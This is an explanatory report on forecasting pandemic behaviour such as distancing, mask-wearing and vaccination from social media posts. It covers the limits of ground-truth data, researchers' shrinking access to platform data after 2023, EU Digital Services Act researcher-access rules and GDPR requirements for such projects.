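# Predicting public behaviour in a pandemic from limited social media data

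## What does it mean to predict public behaviour from social media?

Predicting public behaviour from social media means using posts on platforms such as Twitter (now X), Facebook or Reddit to estimate what a population is doing, or will soon do, during an outbreak. Public behaviour here means actions that affect the course of a disease, such as keeping a distance from others, wearing masks, accepting a vaccine, stockpiling and seeking medical help. Health authorities care most about adherence, which means following public health measures. The field draws on epidemiology, survey statistics and computer science, and grew quickly during COVID-19.

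The British government's position in March 2020 shows why authorities want such estimates. On 16 March it began to recommend social distancing. Two days later the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers in a crisis, discussed closing schools and restricting London further. According to the *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020), the measures already in force would have a significant effect only if compliance was good, and the group had no reliable data on compliance. Reliable data on health effects were two to three weeks away, too late to guide decisions about hospitals that might fill up in that time. *Discussion on London lockdown* (2020), a paper from the same meeting, lists the available evidence on behaviour: a transport figure, reports of a huge rise in supermarket footfall, and a YouGov poll suggesting that 45% of people had stopped going to leisure venues and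 30% had stopped seeing friends. In Lombardy, which was already under lockdown, the regional health commissioner announced that 40% of people were still moving around. The government there had mobile phone data to work with, according to Daily Sabah's *Italians still disregard lockdown rules on coronavirus* (2020).

Surveys do not always take weeks, although researchers often give this as a reason to use social media instead. By 23 March, the day the British government ordered people to stay at home, SAGE already had a nationally representative survey from the Office for National Statistics, which had done the fieldwork over the weekend. The *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) also list footfall in London's transport hubs (down 80% to 90%) and in its parks (roughly three times the usual level). The quick surveys lacked detail. SAGE wanted to know where, how often and with whom people were in contact,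 but had mostly general statements that they were complying. Its behavioural subgroup, SPI-B, reviewed the available data in *Current Adherence to Behavioural and Social Interventions in the UK* (2020) and could not establish how well children, or households told to isolate, were adhering. Between 37% and 54% of people covered by the shielding policy were still seeing friends or relatives from outside their home.

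The results of more careful surveys reach the public late. Czeisler, Tynan and colleagues (2020) questioned American adults between 5 and 12 May 2020 for *Public Attitudes, Behaviors, and Beliefs Related to COVID-19* and published the results on 19 June. *Early public adherence with and support for stay-at-home COVID-19 mitigation strategies* reports a survey carried out between 2 and 8 April 2020, but it did not appear in a journal until March 2021. Posts appear within seconds and keep coming. Social media also matters to epidemic modellers. Mays explains in *Harnessing the power of social media for COVID-19 modelling* that their models have traditionally assumed media reports make people more careful, but a popular influencer who doubts the disease or the vaccine may have the opposite effect.

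### What a prediction is checked against

A prediction of behaviour is worth little without ground truth, an independent record of the behaviour itself. Each behaviour has its own.

| Behaviour | Usual ground truth | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at home, distancing | Location data from mobile phones | Whom people met, and anyone without a phone |
| Vaccination | Registers of doses | People who wanted a dose and could not get one |
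| Mask-wearing | Surveys | Whatever respondents forget or would rather not admit |
| Seeking help | Service records, such as calls to the NHS 111 advice line | People who needed help and never called |
| Stockpiling | Retail sales and spending data | Who bought the goods, and why |

Registers are probably the most reliable of these, since someone records each dose at the time. Phone data are less reliable than they look because they track devices rather than people. *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders* (Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues, 2020) counted a device as "at home" on a given day if it stayed within 150 metres of its usual night-time location. Movement fell in 2,295 of the 2,351 American counties that were under mandatory orders and had data. However, a tablet that never leaves the house counts as somebody staying at home, and a person with a phone and a smart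 watch may count twice.

Surveys are weaker still. In the sample of Czeisler and colleagues, 77.3% of American adults reported that they were in self-isolation, while 91.5% had been to a public area in the previous week. At least two-thirds of the sample must have given both answers, so these respondents took self-isolation to be compatible with going out. The sample also did not match the population it was meant to represent. People aged 18 to 24 made up 11.4% of those invited but 3.9% of those who answered. A method that agrees closely with such a survey may be reproducing some of its errors.

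### Describing, nowcasting and forecasting

Research papers use "predict" for three different tasks, and readers often have to work out which one a result involves.

Describing what people say on social media requires only their posts. Daughton, Shelley and colleagues (2021), in *Mining and Validating Social Media Data for COVID-19–Related Human Behaviors*, read 7,278 randomly chosen English tweets from the first five months of 2020 and found that 20.5% were about social distancing. This percentage does not measure how many people kept their distance.

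A nowcast is an estimate of the present before the official figures arrive. *The Twitter Social Mobility Index* (Xu, Dredze and Broniatowski, 2020) measured how much about 3.8 million users travelled each week, using about 470 million tweets tagged with American locations and sent between January 2019 and April 2020. The measure used only the location tags, not the text of the tweets.

A forecast is an estimate of a future value, and far fewer studies make one than use the language of forecasting. In *Social distancing beliefs and human mobility*, Porcher and Renault (2021) counted tweets with phrases such as "stay home" and "wear mask" in each American state on each day, and related the count to Google's mobility figures for the following day. One additional tweet per 100,000 inhabitants was associated with a rise of about 0.3% in time spent at home. They used the previous day's tweets to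 limit reverse causality (people stuck at home have more time to tweet), and same-day tweets gave similar results. Their model accounts for 97.5% of the variation in time at home, but it includes a separate term for every region on every day. Those terms absorb whatever happened in the region that day, which a forecaster could not know the evening before. The study therefore shows an association, which might or might not hold up as a forecast.

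Judging whether social media data improve a prediction requires a baseline forecast made without them, such as repeating last week's value. Behaviour changes slowly most of the time. If 50% of people stay at home this week and 52% do so next week, the baseline is wrong by two points, and a method that uses millions of posts has to do better than that to be worth using. The baseline fails when behaviour shifts suddenly. According to *Mobile device location data reveal human mobility response to state-level stay-at-home orders*, the share of District of Columbia residents staying at home rose from 27% to 54% within two weeks in mid-March 2020, so repeating last week's figure would have missed by about 13 points each week. The rise also came before the stay-at-home order. In most states, the change before the order was larger than the change after it, so a forecast based only on the order would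 have missed most of the change.

How far ahead social media posts can predict behaviour depends on what the people posting know. In *Using Social Media To Predict the Future*, a review, Phillips, Dowling and colleagues (2017) contrast two attempts to forecast football. Tweets about the early matches of the 2014 World Cup predicted the winners no better than chance, since fans do not know who will win. In another study, tweets predicted the time of a match to within eight hours, up to six days ahead, because fans do know when they are going to a game. People also know whether they plan to get vaccinated or visit family at a holiday, so posts about these plans may predict behaviour a little way ahead. But people do not always do what they plan, and SPI-B left intentions out of its review of adherence. Phillips and colleagues add that forecasting can be at most as successful as nowcasting,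 because the future is harder to estimate than the present.

### From behaviour to forecast

Several steps separate what a person does from a forecast about the population. The person posts something, researchers collect some of the posts and turn them into a measure, and then they fit a forecast to that measure. Daughton and colleagues reported their data losses in enough detail to trace them through these steps.

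Most behaviour never appears in social media posts. People who stay at home seldom announce it, and most of the tweets that Daughton's team labelled were impersonal: links to articles, opinions, wishes that other people would wear masks. Tweets in which users described their own conduct, or something they had seen themselves, were a small fraction and hardly varied over time, so the rise and fall in the data came from the impersonal tweets. Phillips and colleagues compare users to sensors, but point out that sensors, unlike users, do not normally react to one another. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, users of Reddit and other sites talked each other into naming the wrong man as a suspect. Talk of empty shelves in a pandemic could presumably spread in the same way, well beyond the places where the shelves are empty.

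Collecting the data leaves out still more. The Los Alamos team worked from a public archive whose creators had searched Twitter for 14 keywords and added more keywords and accounts as the pandemic went on. The archive held a 1% sample of matching tweets, about 270 million by mid-July 2020, and the team retrieved 84% of them.

The team built its measure with classifiers, which are programs that sort posts into categories. Of the tweets that the main classifier marked as being about social distancing, 73% were, and it found 59% of all the tweets that were about it. Classifiers for symptom monitoring, hygiene and masks did so poorly that the team dropped them. The social distancing category covered tweets both for and against distancing, including arguments that lockdowns were unnecessary, so a rise in the measure could mean more adherence, more complaint or just more news.

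Finally, the measure has to predict future behaviour. The team compared the weekly share of distancing tweets in each state with phone mobility and found a moderate average correlation of –0.42, where –1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In most states, however, mobility reached its lowest point before the tweets peaked, so the tweets are of some use for estimating current behaviour but of very little for forecasting it. Even a measure that predicts behaviour one month may fail the next if users' habits or the platform change.

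### Limited access

Researchers obtain most posts through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software request a platform's data. The platform decides what data to provide. Limited access means that researchers see only part of the platform's data, and it was common long before Twitter ended free access to its API in 2023.

Social media data can be limited in several ways. A platform may charge more than a university or health department can pay, or grant access only to certain applicants or projects. It may supply only a sample of its data. *Content and User Engagement of Health-Related Behavior Tweets* contrasts search tools built on Twitter's free API, which reached only a small sample of tweets, with a tool that could reach every public tweet matching a query. A platform may also release aggregates instead of individual records, as Google did with its mobility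 reports. *Twitter mobility dynamics during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that the figures in those reports are only relative. Users shrink the data further when they delete posts or close accounts. Laws also restrict what researchers may collect, keep and share, even when the platform is willing to provide the data.

Users limit the data further by choosing whether to share their location, and Porcher and Renault estimate that only 1% to 2% of tweets carry one. They still gathered 402,005 located tweets about social distancing between mid-February and the end of May 2020. Over those 107 days, that averages about 77 a day for each state but little more than one a day for each American county, so they abandoned county-level analysis. Local health departments, which need local figures, are therefore the first to lose out when access to data shrinks.

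### Origins of the field

Gunther Eysenbach coined the term "infodemiology" in the early 2000s. *Scoping Review on Search Queries and Social Media for Disease Surveillance* quotes its definition as "the science of distribution and determinants of information in an electronic medium". Infoveillance is the same approach applied to surveillance. The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic was the first in which researchers could try it with Twitter. Chew and Eysenbach (2010), in *Pandemics in the Age of Twitter*, archived over two million tweets from May to December 2009 and coded the content of 5,395 of them. They presented the method as a complement to surveys, which can be costly and slow. Signorini, Segre and Polgreen (2011), in *The Use of Twitter to Track Levels of Disease Activity*, used tweets to track both public concern and disease activity, and suggested that tweets might help to forecast behaviour.

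Most of the work since then has tracked disease. Of the 32 early studies in the scoping review, 23 were about influenza surveillance. *Innovating health prevention models in detecting infectious disease outbreaks* (Giancotti, Lopreite and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 systematic reviews that together include 3,704 primary studies, though some are probably counted more than once. There seems to be no comparable count of studies on behaviour. A later review, *When Infodemic Meets Epidemic*, organises the literature around epidemic monitoring, misinformation and mental health, and has no separate question on what people do.

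The imbalance is probably due in large part to which ground truth is available. Collier, Son and Nguyen (2011), in *OMG U got flu?*, built one of the early classifiers for self-protective behaviour, with categories for avoiding people, extra hygiene, seeking medicine or vaccines, and wearing a mask. They checked its output against laboratory counts of H1N1 in the United States, which came out every week. It is hard to think of an equivalent for avoided crowds. The correlation was moderately strong, at 0.68 for avoidance, hygiene and medicine combined, but covered only twelve weeks. They found no evidence that the messages gave early warning of rises in laboratory cases, and their classifier found no tweets about wearing a mask in an archive of 97 million from that winter.

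## What platform data can researchers get?

Researchers could get far more platform data during COVID-19 than they can now, and most of it came from Twitter. In the first months of the pandemic they mainly used Twitter's standard free channels. In April 2020 Twitter opened a free stream of public tweets about COVID-19 to approved researchers and developers. Early in 2021 it added an academic track to its API, which let verified academics search the full archive of public tweets and, according to The Japan Times (2023), collect about 10 million tweets a month.

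The archive was probably more useful to forecasters than the monthly allowance. A model has to learn from past weeks, including ordinary ones before the outbreak, and a team that starts collecting when a crisis begins has no record of those earlier weeks. According to *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), the academic track returned almost complete sets of tweets for a wide variety of search terms, except for tweets that users had since deleted. *From Pro, Anti to Informative and Hesitant* (2024), a study of attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, used the archive search because it covered all public tweets, while the standard search covered 1%.

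For Facebook and Instagram, researchers had CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that displayed public posts and the reactions to them. It covered only pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *Post-Post-API Age*). Researchers could therefore follow what health departments, news outlets and campaigners posted about masks, but not what ordinary users wrote about wearing them.

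### What closed in 2023 and 2024

In February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API. It introduced paid tiers in March (The Verge, *Twitter just closed the book on academic research*, 2023). The enterprise tier cost $42,000 a month, according to *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024). Mimizuka and colleagues list two lower tiers, at $100 a month for 10,000 tweets and $5,000 a month for one million.

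Some studies are still affordable at those prices. Gathering the 402,005 located tweets about distancing that Porcher and Renault collected would take more than three years on the $100 tier but one month on the $5,000 tier. A forecast that runs all year would cost $60,000 on the $5,000 tier, for a tenth of the tweets that academics used to get free. Meta, which owns Facebook, closed CrowdTangle in 2024.

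In September 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology companies, surveyed researchers about the Twitter closure. Bruns (2024) reports the results in *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API*, citing a conference talk by Megan Brown. Some 168 research groups responded, and about 60% of their projects had stalled, ended or moved to other platforms. The coalition had campaigned against the new prices and surveyed people affected by the change, so the 60% figure does not apply to Twitter research as a whole.

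Accounts of the survey also differ on how much researchers feared being sued. Bruns reports that more than half of Twitter researchers had cancelled projects for that reason. Josephine Lukito, one of the researchers behind the survey, told Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) only that about half of respondents were concerned about legal action, which is probably more accurate. Researchers had some grounds for concern. In July 2023, X (formerly Twitter) sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its reports on hate speech. A federal judge later dismissed the case and found that X had brought it to punish criticism, according to Tech Policy Press.

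To measure the effect on publications, Murtfeldt and colleagues searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024, with public health among the main disciplines. The annual number of studies grew by a median of 25% a year until 2023 and then fell by 13%. The team expects a further decline, because much of the research published in 2024 probably used tweets collected before the closure. Researchers can still use old tweets to study COVID-19, but not to predict behaviour in a new outbreak. They also lost tools that depended on the API. For example, Botometer had helped them detect automated accounts, whose posts do not show how people behave.

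### What each platform offers in late 2026

| Platform | Who can get data | What they get | Where they can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Anyone who pays; eligible researchers free of charge once X carries out its commitments to the EU | Public posts, up to a cap | Their own computers |
| Facebook, Instagram and Threads (Meta Content Library) | Approved researchers whose institution signs an agreement | Public posts from accounts with at least 100 followers, up to 500,000 records a week | A secure environment, with review of anything they export |
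| TikTok | Approved researchers | Public videos by adults, up to 100,000 records a day | An environment with limits set by TikTok |
| Reddit | Approved applicants and paying customers | Public posts and comments | Wherever Reddit's terms allow |
| YouTube | Registered developers; academics can apply for more | Details of public videos, and comments | Their own computers |
| Weibo | Mostly researchers who crawl the site | Whatever they manage to collect | Their own computers |
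| Bluesky | Anyone | Public posts | Their own computers |
| Mastodon | Anyone, subject to the rules of each server | Public posts, server by server | Their own computers |

The terms for Meta and TikTok come mainly from *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Bekavac and Mayer also tested how much the two research tools leave out. They ran one automated account on Instagram during the 2024 American election campaign and one on TikTok during the German campaign of early 2025. They saved everything the platforms recommended to the accounts, more than 4,000 posts, and looked for the same posts through the research tools. They could access about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

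The Instagram figure came from a rule that gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts in the feed. Meta has since lowered the threshold, to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. The current threshold would exclude about 2.5% of the same feed. However, Bekavac and Mayer counted posts that Instagram recommended, which tend to come from popular accounts. Someone who mentions wearing a mask to the shops may well have fewer than 100 followers or a private account, so researchers presumably miss a much higher share of such posts.

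Posts also disappear. When the pair searched again for the TikTok posts in their sample over the following weeks, 18% to 23% were no longer available. At the last check, 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. If TikTok or its users removed posts about a disputed health measure at a similar rate, a team collecting late would undercount one or both sides of the dispute. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete any posts that are no longer available, so even a team that collected early would have to discard them. Neither research tool provides live broadcasts or Instagram's short-lived Stories.

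The quotas would allow a modest forecasting project. Meta permits 1,000 queries in any seven days, or about 142 a day. A team that ran one query a day for each of five behaviours in each of the 27 EU countries would use 135 a day, leaving almost none for corrections. Delays are a smaller problem. New TikTok videos can take up to 48 hours to appear, and posts by newly created accounts on Meta's platforms can take up to four days.

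A forecaster also has to compare posts with data on actual behaviour, but the platforms' terms restrict this. Meta forbids researchers to link its data with outside datasets without written approval, and TikTok forbids linking at the level of the user or device. A team can presumably still export a weekly count of posts about masks and compare it with a national survey, if the reviewers release the count in time.

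Approval can take much longer than the week between Britain's distancing advice and its stay-at-home order. One American laboratory head told Mimizuka and colleagues that the agreement for the Meta Content Library had taken several weeks, perhaps a few months. Platforms also expect a separate application for each research question, although questions change quickly in an outbreak. In the survey by Mimizuka and colleagues, TikTok had refused ten of 21 applicants and accepted none, while X had refused nine of 31 and accepted nine. Meta had accepted six of 19 applicants to the Content Library, and YouTube five of 11. Most of the others were still waiting. The survey is small, and approval rates may have changed since it was done in 2024.

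Researchers who did get access found faults. One compared the TikTok API's results with a politician's profile, which showed 12 videos for September. The API returned 10, then 9 when the researcher repeated the query. Another was entitled to 100,000 videos a day but never came close to that number because of server errors. Such errors matter to forecasters because a change in the number of videos returned can look like a change in public behaviour.

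Reddit began charging for its API in 2023. Two of the researchers interviewed described applying for access. One never received an answer, and the other learned of the refusal from an employee at a workshop. Weibo has no obligations under the European rules, and much research on it uses posts that academics collect themselves, for instance by following a large pool of users.

The most open networks are small. In *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring*, Salathé and Mohanty (2025) recommend Bluesky and Mastodon because no single company can cut off Mastodon's data and Bluesky's developers have favoured open access from the start. Some Mastodon servers, however, forbid data mining without consent. Salathé and Mohanty tried out health monitoring on Mastodon posts but did not check the results against health records. They also cite a finding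 that Threads, Bluesky and Mastodon each reach at most 2% of people worldwide for news.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law regulating online platforms, requires the largest platforms to provide data to researchers, so access in the EU no longer depends entirely on a platform's goodwill. The requirement applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission designated Reddit in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. A platform's duties begin four months after the Commission notifies it, so Reddit's should begin around the end of 2026.

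The European Commission (2025) describes two ways of getting data. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the platform and can work at a non-profit organisation rather than a university. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need. The platform must provide access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Researchers outside Europe may also apply.

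Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see, for example records of which posts the platform showed to whom. Here a public authority decides on the request:

1. The researcher prepares a proposal explaining which data the project needs and why, together with a data management plan and an assessment of the privacy risks.
2. The researcher submits it to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the Act. The final decision lies with the coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base, which for most of the large platforms is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
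3. The coordinator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interests in the project and will publish the results free of charge. If satisfied, it grants the status of "vetted researcher" for that project.
4. The coordinator sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets.

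Coordinators had not approved any request under this procedure by mid-September 2026, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Weller also said that coordinators go through several rounds with applicants. A study of several platforms requires a separate application for each. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes an earlier attempt in which 27 requests across all EU member states produced no meaningful data.

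It is also unclear which data researchers may ask for. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the Act does not define "data". In a consultation on the detailed rules, Amazon and Booking.com wanted to limit the term to quantitative raw datasets, X objected to giving access to raw data, and Meta argued that platforms should not have to create new data. A health forecaster would probably like a daily count of all posts about masks in each region, including those from private accounts. If Meta's argument is accepted, a platform that does not already compile such a count could refuse to produce it.

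### Would a forecast of mask-wearing qualify?

Under both parts of Article 40, researchers may use the data only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. The Act's list of those risks, which Peers summarises, includes public health. This seems to favour a project on mask-wearing, and The Living Library describes the definition of systemic risk as broad and open-ended.

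But under the Act, a systemic risk has to come from the design or functioning of the service, or from the way people use it. Someone who forecasts mask-wearing from posts is using the platform to measure behaviour, and the risk to health comes from a virus. *Seeing in the dark*, a legal analysis of the access rules, cites earlier commentators who noticed that this condition leaves out social media data that could help to detect early signs of pandemics.

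The Commission rejected a narrow reading of systemic risk in its decision against X, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. X is challenging that decision in court, arguing in part that the Commission interpreted Article 40(12) of the DSA too broadly, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026).

A forecast on its own therefore probably does not qualify. A study of whether false claims on a platform lead people to stop wearing masks very probably qualifies, though it would need much the same data and the same measure of mask-wearing. The team could publish its findings about the false claims, but a weekly forecast for a health ministry, made from the same data, would be much harder to defend as research into systemic risks. American teams may apply, but the risk must arise in the EU, so a project about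 mask-wearing in Ohio would not qualify.

The Act's emergency provisions do not give researchers more access. In a crisis that seriously threatens public health or security, Article 36 lets the Commission require the largest platforms to assess whether their services contribute to the threat, take measures against it and report back. Researchers gain no right to see these reports or the data behind them. Article 48 allows for voluntary crisis protocols, which mainly concern how platforms display reliable information and cooperate with authorities. In a pandemic, researchers would have the same two procedures as before, with the same waiting times unless regulators chose to work faster.

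### Enforcement so far

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, in its first decision that a platform had breached the Act. Researchers' access was one of three grounds, along with X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. According to Digital Watch, X had applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviews, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting data independently. Under the decision, platforms may not use prices to restrict research, turn researchers away because of their affiliation or location, or ban eligible researchers from scraping, which means automatically collecting data from a site's public pages without using its API.

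X sued in February 2026 to overturn the decision, and the American government announced that it would join the case on X's side, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports. X has meanwhile agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data, screen their applications faster and stop prohibiting them from scraping, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026 and gave X until mid-January 2027 to carry it out. A month earlier, the Board for Digital Services, which represents the national coordinators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X would audit its own compliance.

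If X keeps to the plan, researchers who study systemic risks in the EU will no longer have to pay the prices above. Everyone else still will, which may include most forecasters of behaviour. The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok breached their duty to provide public data, citing burdensome procedures and incomplete or unreliable results.

Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent of Article 40 in operation. A taskforce set up by the public body Smart Data Research UK published proposals on 9 September 2026. *Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarises its three recommendations: clearer legal guidance for scraping in the public interest, a standard process for data donation (in which users give researchers their own data), and a new statutory body to manage access to the platforms' data. The taskforce also wants platforms to keep providing APIs, particularly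 for research that needs real-time data, as any nowcast does.

These proposals will take effect at different times. Scraping is already in use, and guidance could come soon, but the taskforce report's lead author expects the new body to take time because ministers would first have to settle its funding, governance and technical design. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) also describes data donation as largely retrospective at present, which limits its use for following a fast-moving outbreak. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains the legal powers for a British access scheme, and these cover research into online safety matters. A forecast of mask-wearing might therefore face the same difficulty in Britain as in the EU.

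### Why platforms restrict access

Platforms defend their restrictions partly on privacy grounds. In 2018 it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through a researcher's app, and Facebook responded by cutting off most outside access. The concern is legitimate, because a collection of public posts can reveal a person's illnesses or whereabouts, and European data protection law puts obligations on researchers too. Critics reply that platforms protect privacy selectively. Bruns notes that the same companies sell their data, and Bekavac and Mayer point out that commercial scraping firms obtain richer datasets than academics are allowed to use.

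Money is another reason. Twitter was looking for revenue when it ended free access, and Musk claimed that scammers had abused the API, according to Fortune (2023). Abuse does not explain why Twitter closed the academic track, whose users it had verified. Revenue is a stronger explanation, since running an API costs money and commercial users can pay. But most university researchers cannot pay enterprise prices, so charging them probably brings in little.

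Companies have become even more cautious about sharing posts because they are valuable for training language models, which learn from very large amounts of text. A platform that gives its posts away loses the chance to sell them or to gain an advantage with its own models. Salathé and Mohanty cite X's ban on using its content for training and Reddit's agreement to license its posts to OpenAI. A health forecaster only needs to sort and count posts, and a contract could allow this but forbid training language models on them. That would not fully reassure a platform, which cannot easily check what happens to data on a university's computers. Keeping the data in a secure environment solves this problem, but brings the delays and export reviews described above.

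### The faulty Facebook dataset

Researchers with official access still depend on the platform to supply the data it promised. Social Science One, a partnership that began in 2018, gave approved academics a large dataset on the links that Facebook users had viewed and shared. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not infer from their activity. Mimizuka and colleagues attribute the gap to production errors.

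Such an omission would badly distort a forecast of behaviour. In the United States, views on masks and vaccines closely followed party lines during COVID-19, so a dataset restricted to politically engaged users would probably have exaggerated both enthusiasm and refusal. More data would not have corrected the error, because the missing half of users were all left out for the same reason. Researchers could not have detected the problem from the dataset alone. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it by comparing the data with a report on popular content that Facebook had published separately.

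## What do privacy law and privacy techniques allow?

Researchers who obtain posts from a platform still have to follow privacy law. In the EU this mainly means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person, including posts that anyone can read. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) state that the GDPR applies to scraping whenever the scraped material includes personal data. The draft covers only private organisations that gather training data, but this point does not depend on what the data are for, so it should apply to forecasters too.

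Many posts about a pandemic also contain health data, such as a mention of a fever or a second vaccine dose. Health data is one of the "special categories" that the GDPR protects most strictly. Inferred information also counts, so a classifier that labels a complaint about tasteless coffee as a likely infection produces health data that the user never stated. Posts about behaviour vary more in what they reveal. Wearing a mask on the bus reveals little, but a user who mentions shielding is probably in poor health, and a user who refuses a vaccine may reveal a religious or political belief, which is also a special category.

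### What the GDPR requires of a forecasting project

The most detailed guidance for researchers is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, published as a draft for comment in April 2026.

A project needs a legal basis before it collects any data. Consent is one, but a team can hardly ask hundreds of thousands of strangers for it. A university can instead rely on a task in the public interest if national or EU law gives it that task. The Board cites such laws in Finland, France and Sweden, among others. A private institute without such a law can rely on its "legitimate interest", but it must weigh the value of the research against users' rights and reasonable expectations. The Board lets it give research considerable weight in that balance. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interest for their official tasks, so a health ministry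 that wants to run its own forecast needs a law that authorises the work.

Using health data requires an exception as well as a legal basis. The most obvious exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but the threshold is high. In the Board's example, a psychology institute may collect health information from young adults' public profiles because profiles on that platform become public only when users actively choose it. The institute also replaces names with codes, informs the users through the platform and lets them object. Accounts on X are public unless the user changes a setting, so a team using X would find the exception harder to rely on. The exception also covers only what people reveal about themselves. It would not cover a woman's post that her father is in hospital with COVID-19, because he did not make that information public himself.

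Otherwise, a team can rely on a national law that permits research with health data. The Board cites examples from Denmark, Germany and five other countries, but has not reviewed them. These laws differ, so a forecast for all of Europe may need a separate legal check for each country.

The GDPR relaxes several rules for scientific research. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose and keep data for longer than usual, which helps forecasters, who need posts from earlier outbreaks to fit a model. In return, they must practise data minimisation, using no more personal data than the work requires. They should use anonymous data where possible and otherwise pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Pseudonymisation protects users rather poorly, since anyone can paste the text of a post into a search box and find the account. It is safer to classify each post, add it to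 a count and discard the text. But a team that wants to correct for the age or sex of its users has to collect more data about them and must be able to justify doing so.

Large-scale use of health data also requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures to reduce those risks. A team could write most of it before an outbreak, then add only the details of the disease.

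It is less certain whether a forecast counts as scientific research. The Board lists six factors, and a project that meets all of them is presumed to qualify. The GDPR's preamble expressly includes public health studies conducted in the public interest, so a study that tests whether posts predict mask-wearing should qualify. Once the method is settled and the same program sends a ministry a weekly forecast, the work looks more like official surveillance, which would probably need its own basis in public health law.

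The GDPR may soon define scientific research for the first time. The European Commission proposed the definition in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, as Wyber (2026) explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and talks with the European Parliament come next. In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, which dates from November, Science Europe asks lawmakers to define research by its methods rather than by its expected contribution to innovation. Forecasters would benefit from that wording, because a weekly forecast that repeats an established method is not very innovative.

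The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* describes the approach in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), under which the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. A national count of posts about masks should be anonymous for everyone, but if a village's count is three, neighbours might be able to tell who posted.

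### The September 2026 guidelines and researcher access

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, do not cover how the GDPR applies to researchers who obtain data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The Board had also excluded the subject from its draft (EDPB (2025)). Some of the 33 respondents to the consultation noted the gap, and the Board replied that it would address Article 40 separately, according to its consultation report (EDPB (2026)).

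In the draft, the Board explained that the Digital Services Act does not override the GDPR, and that authorities should apply the two laws compatibly. A researcher who gets access to data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act still needs a legal basis under the GDPR and an exception that allows the use of health data.

It is less clear who is responsible for a mistake. In its response to the Board's draft on research, Meta argued that a platform and the researchers who use its data are normally separate "controllers", each responsible for its own use. This view obviously serves Meta's interests, but it might also help researchers, since a platform that feared liability for their errors would have another reason to restrict their access to data. The Board could start from the draft code of conduct for such data sharing that the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network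 of fact-checkers and academics, published in May 2022 (EDMO, 2024).

American law is more permissive than EU law. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but not to what people write about themselves on a social network. Federal rules on research with human subjects mainly protect private information and exclude surveillance that a public health authority conducts or authorises. Some states have stricter laws on health data, though several exempt information that people have made public. American teams still have to follow the platforms' terms, and the GDPR can apply to them if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

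### What the simpler protections cost a forecaster

Aggregation, or publishing only totals, is the most common protection. It removes detail that forecasters could use, along with the chance to correct mistakes. A team that finds its classifier was counting jokes as reports of illness can correct the totals only if it still has the posts to run a better classifier over.

Data holders usually publish totals and withhold any below a minimum count. Because the withheld figures are always the smallest, the published data can exaggerate a fall in activity. Suppose 20 bus routes each carry 12 people on a normal day, and the minimum is 10. If a lockdown halves travel, each route carries six people and all 20 disappear from the data. Travel has fallen by 50%, but the published total has fallen by 100%. Adding the routes together does not help, because the data holder has already removed them. A forecaster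 would do better to request one total for all 20 routes.

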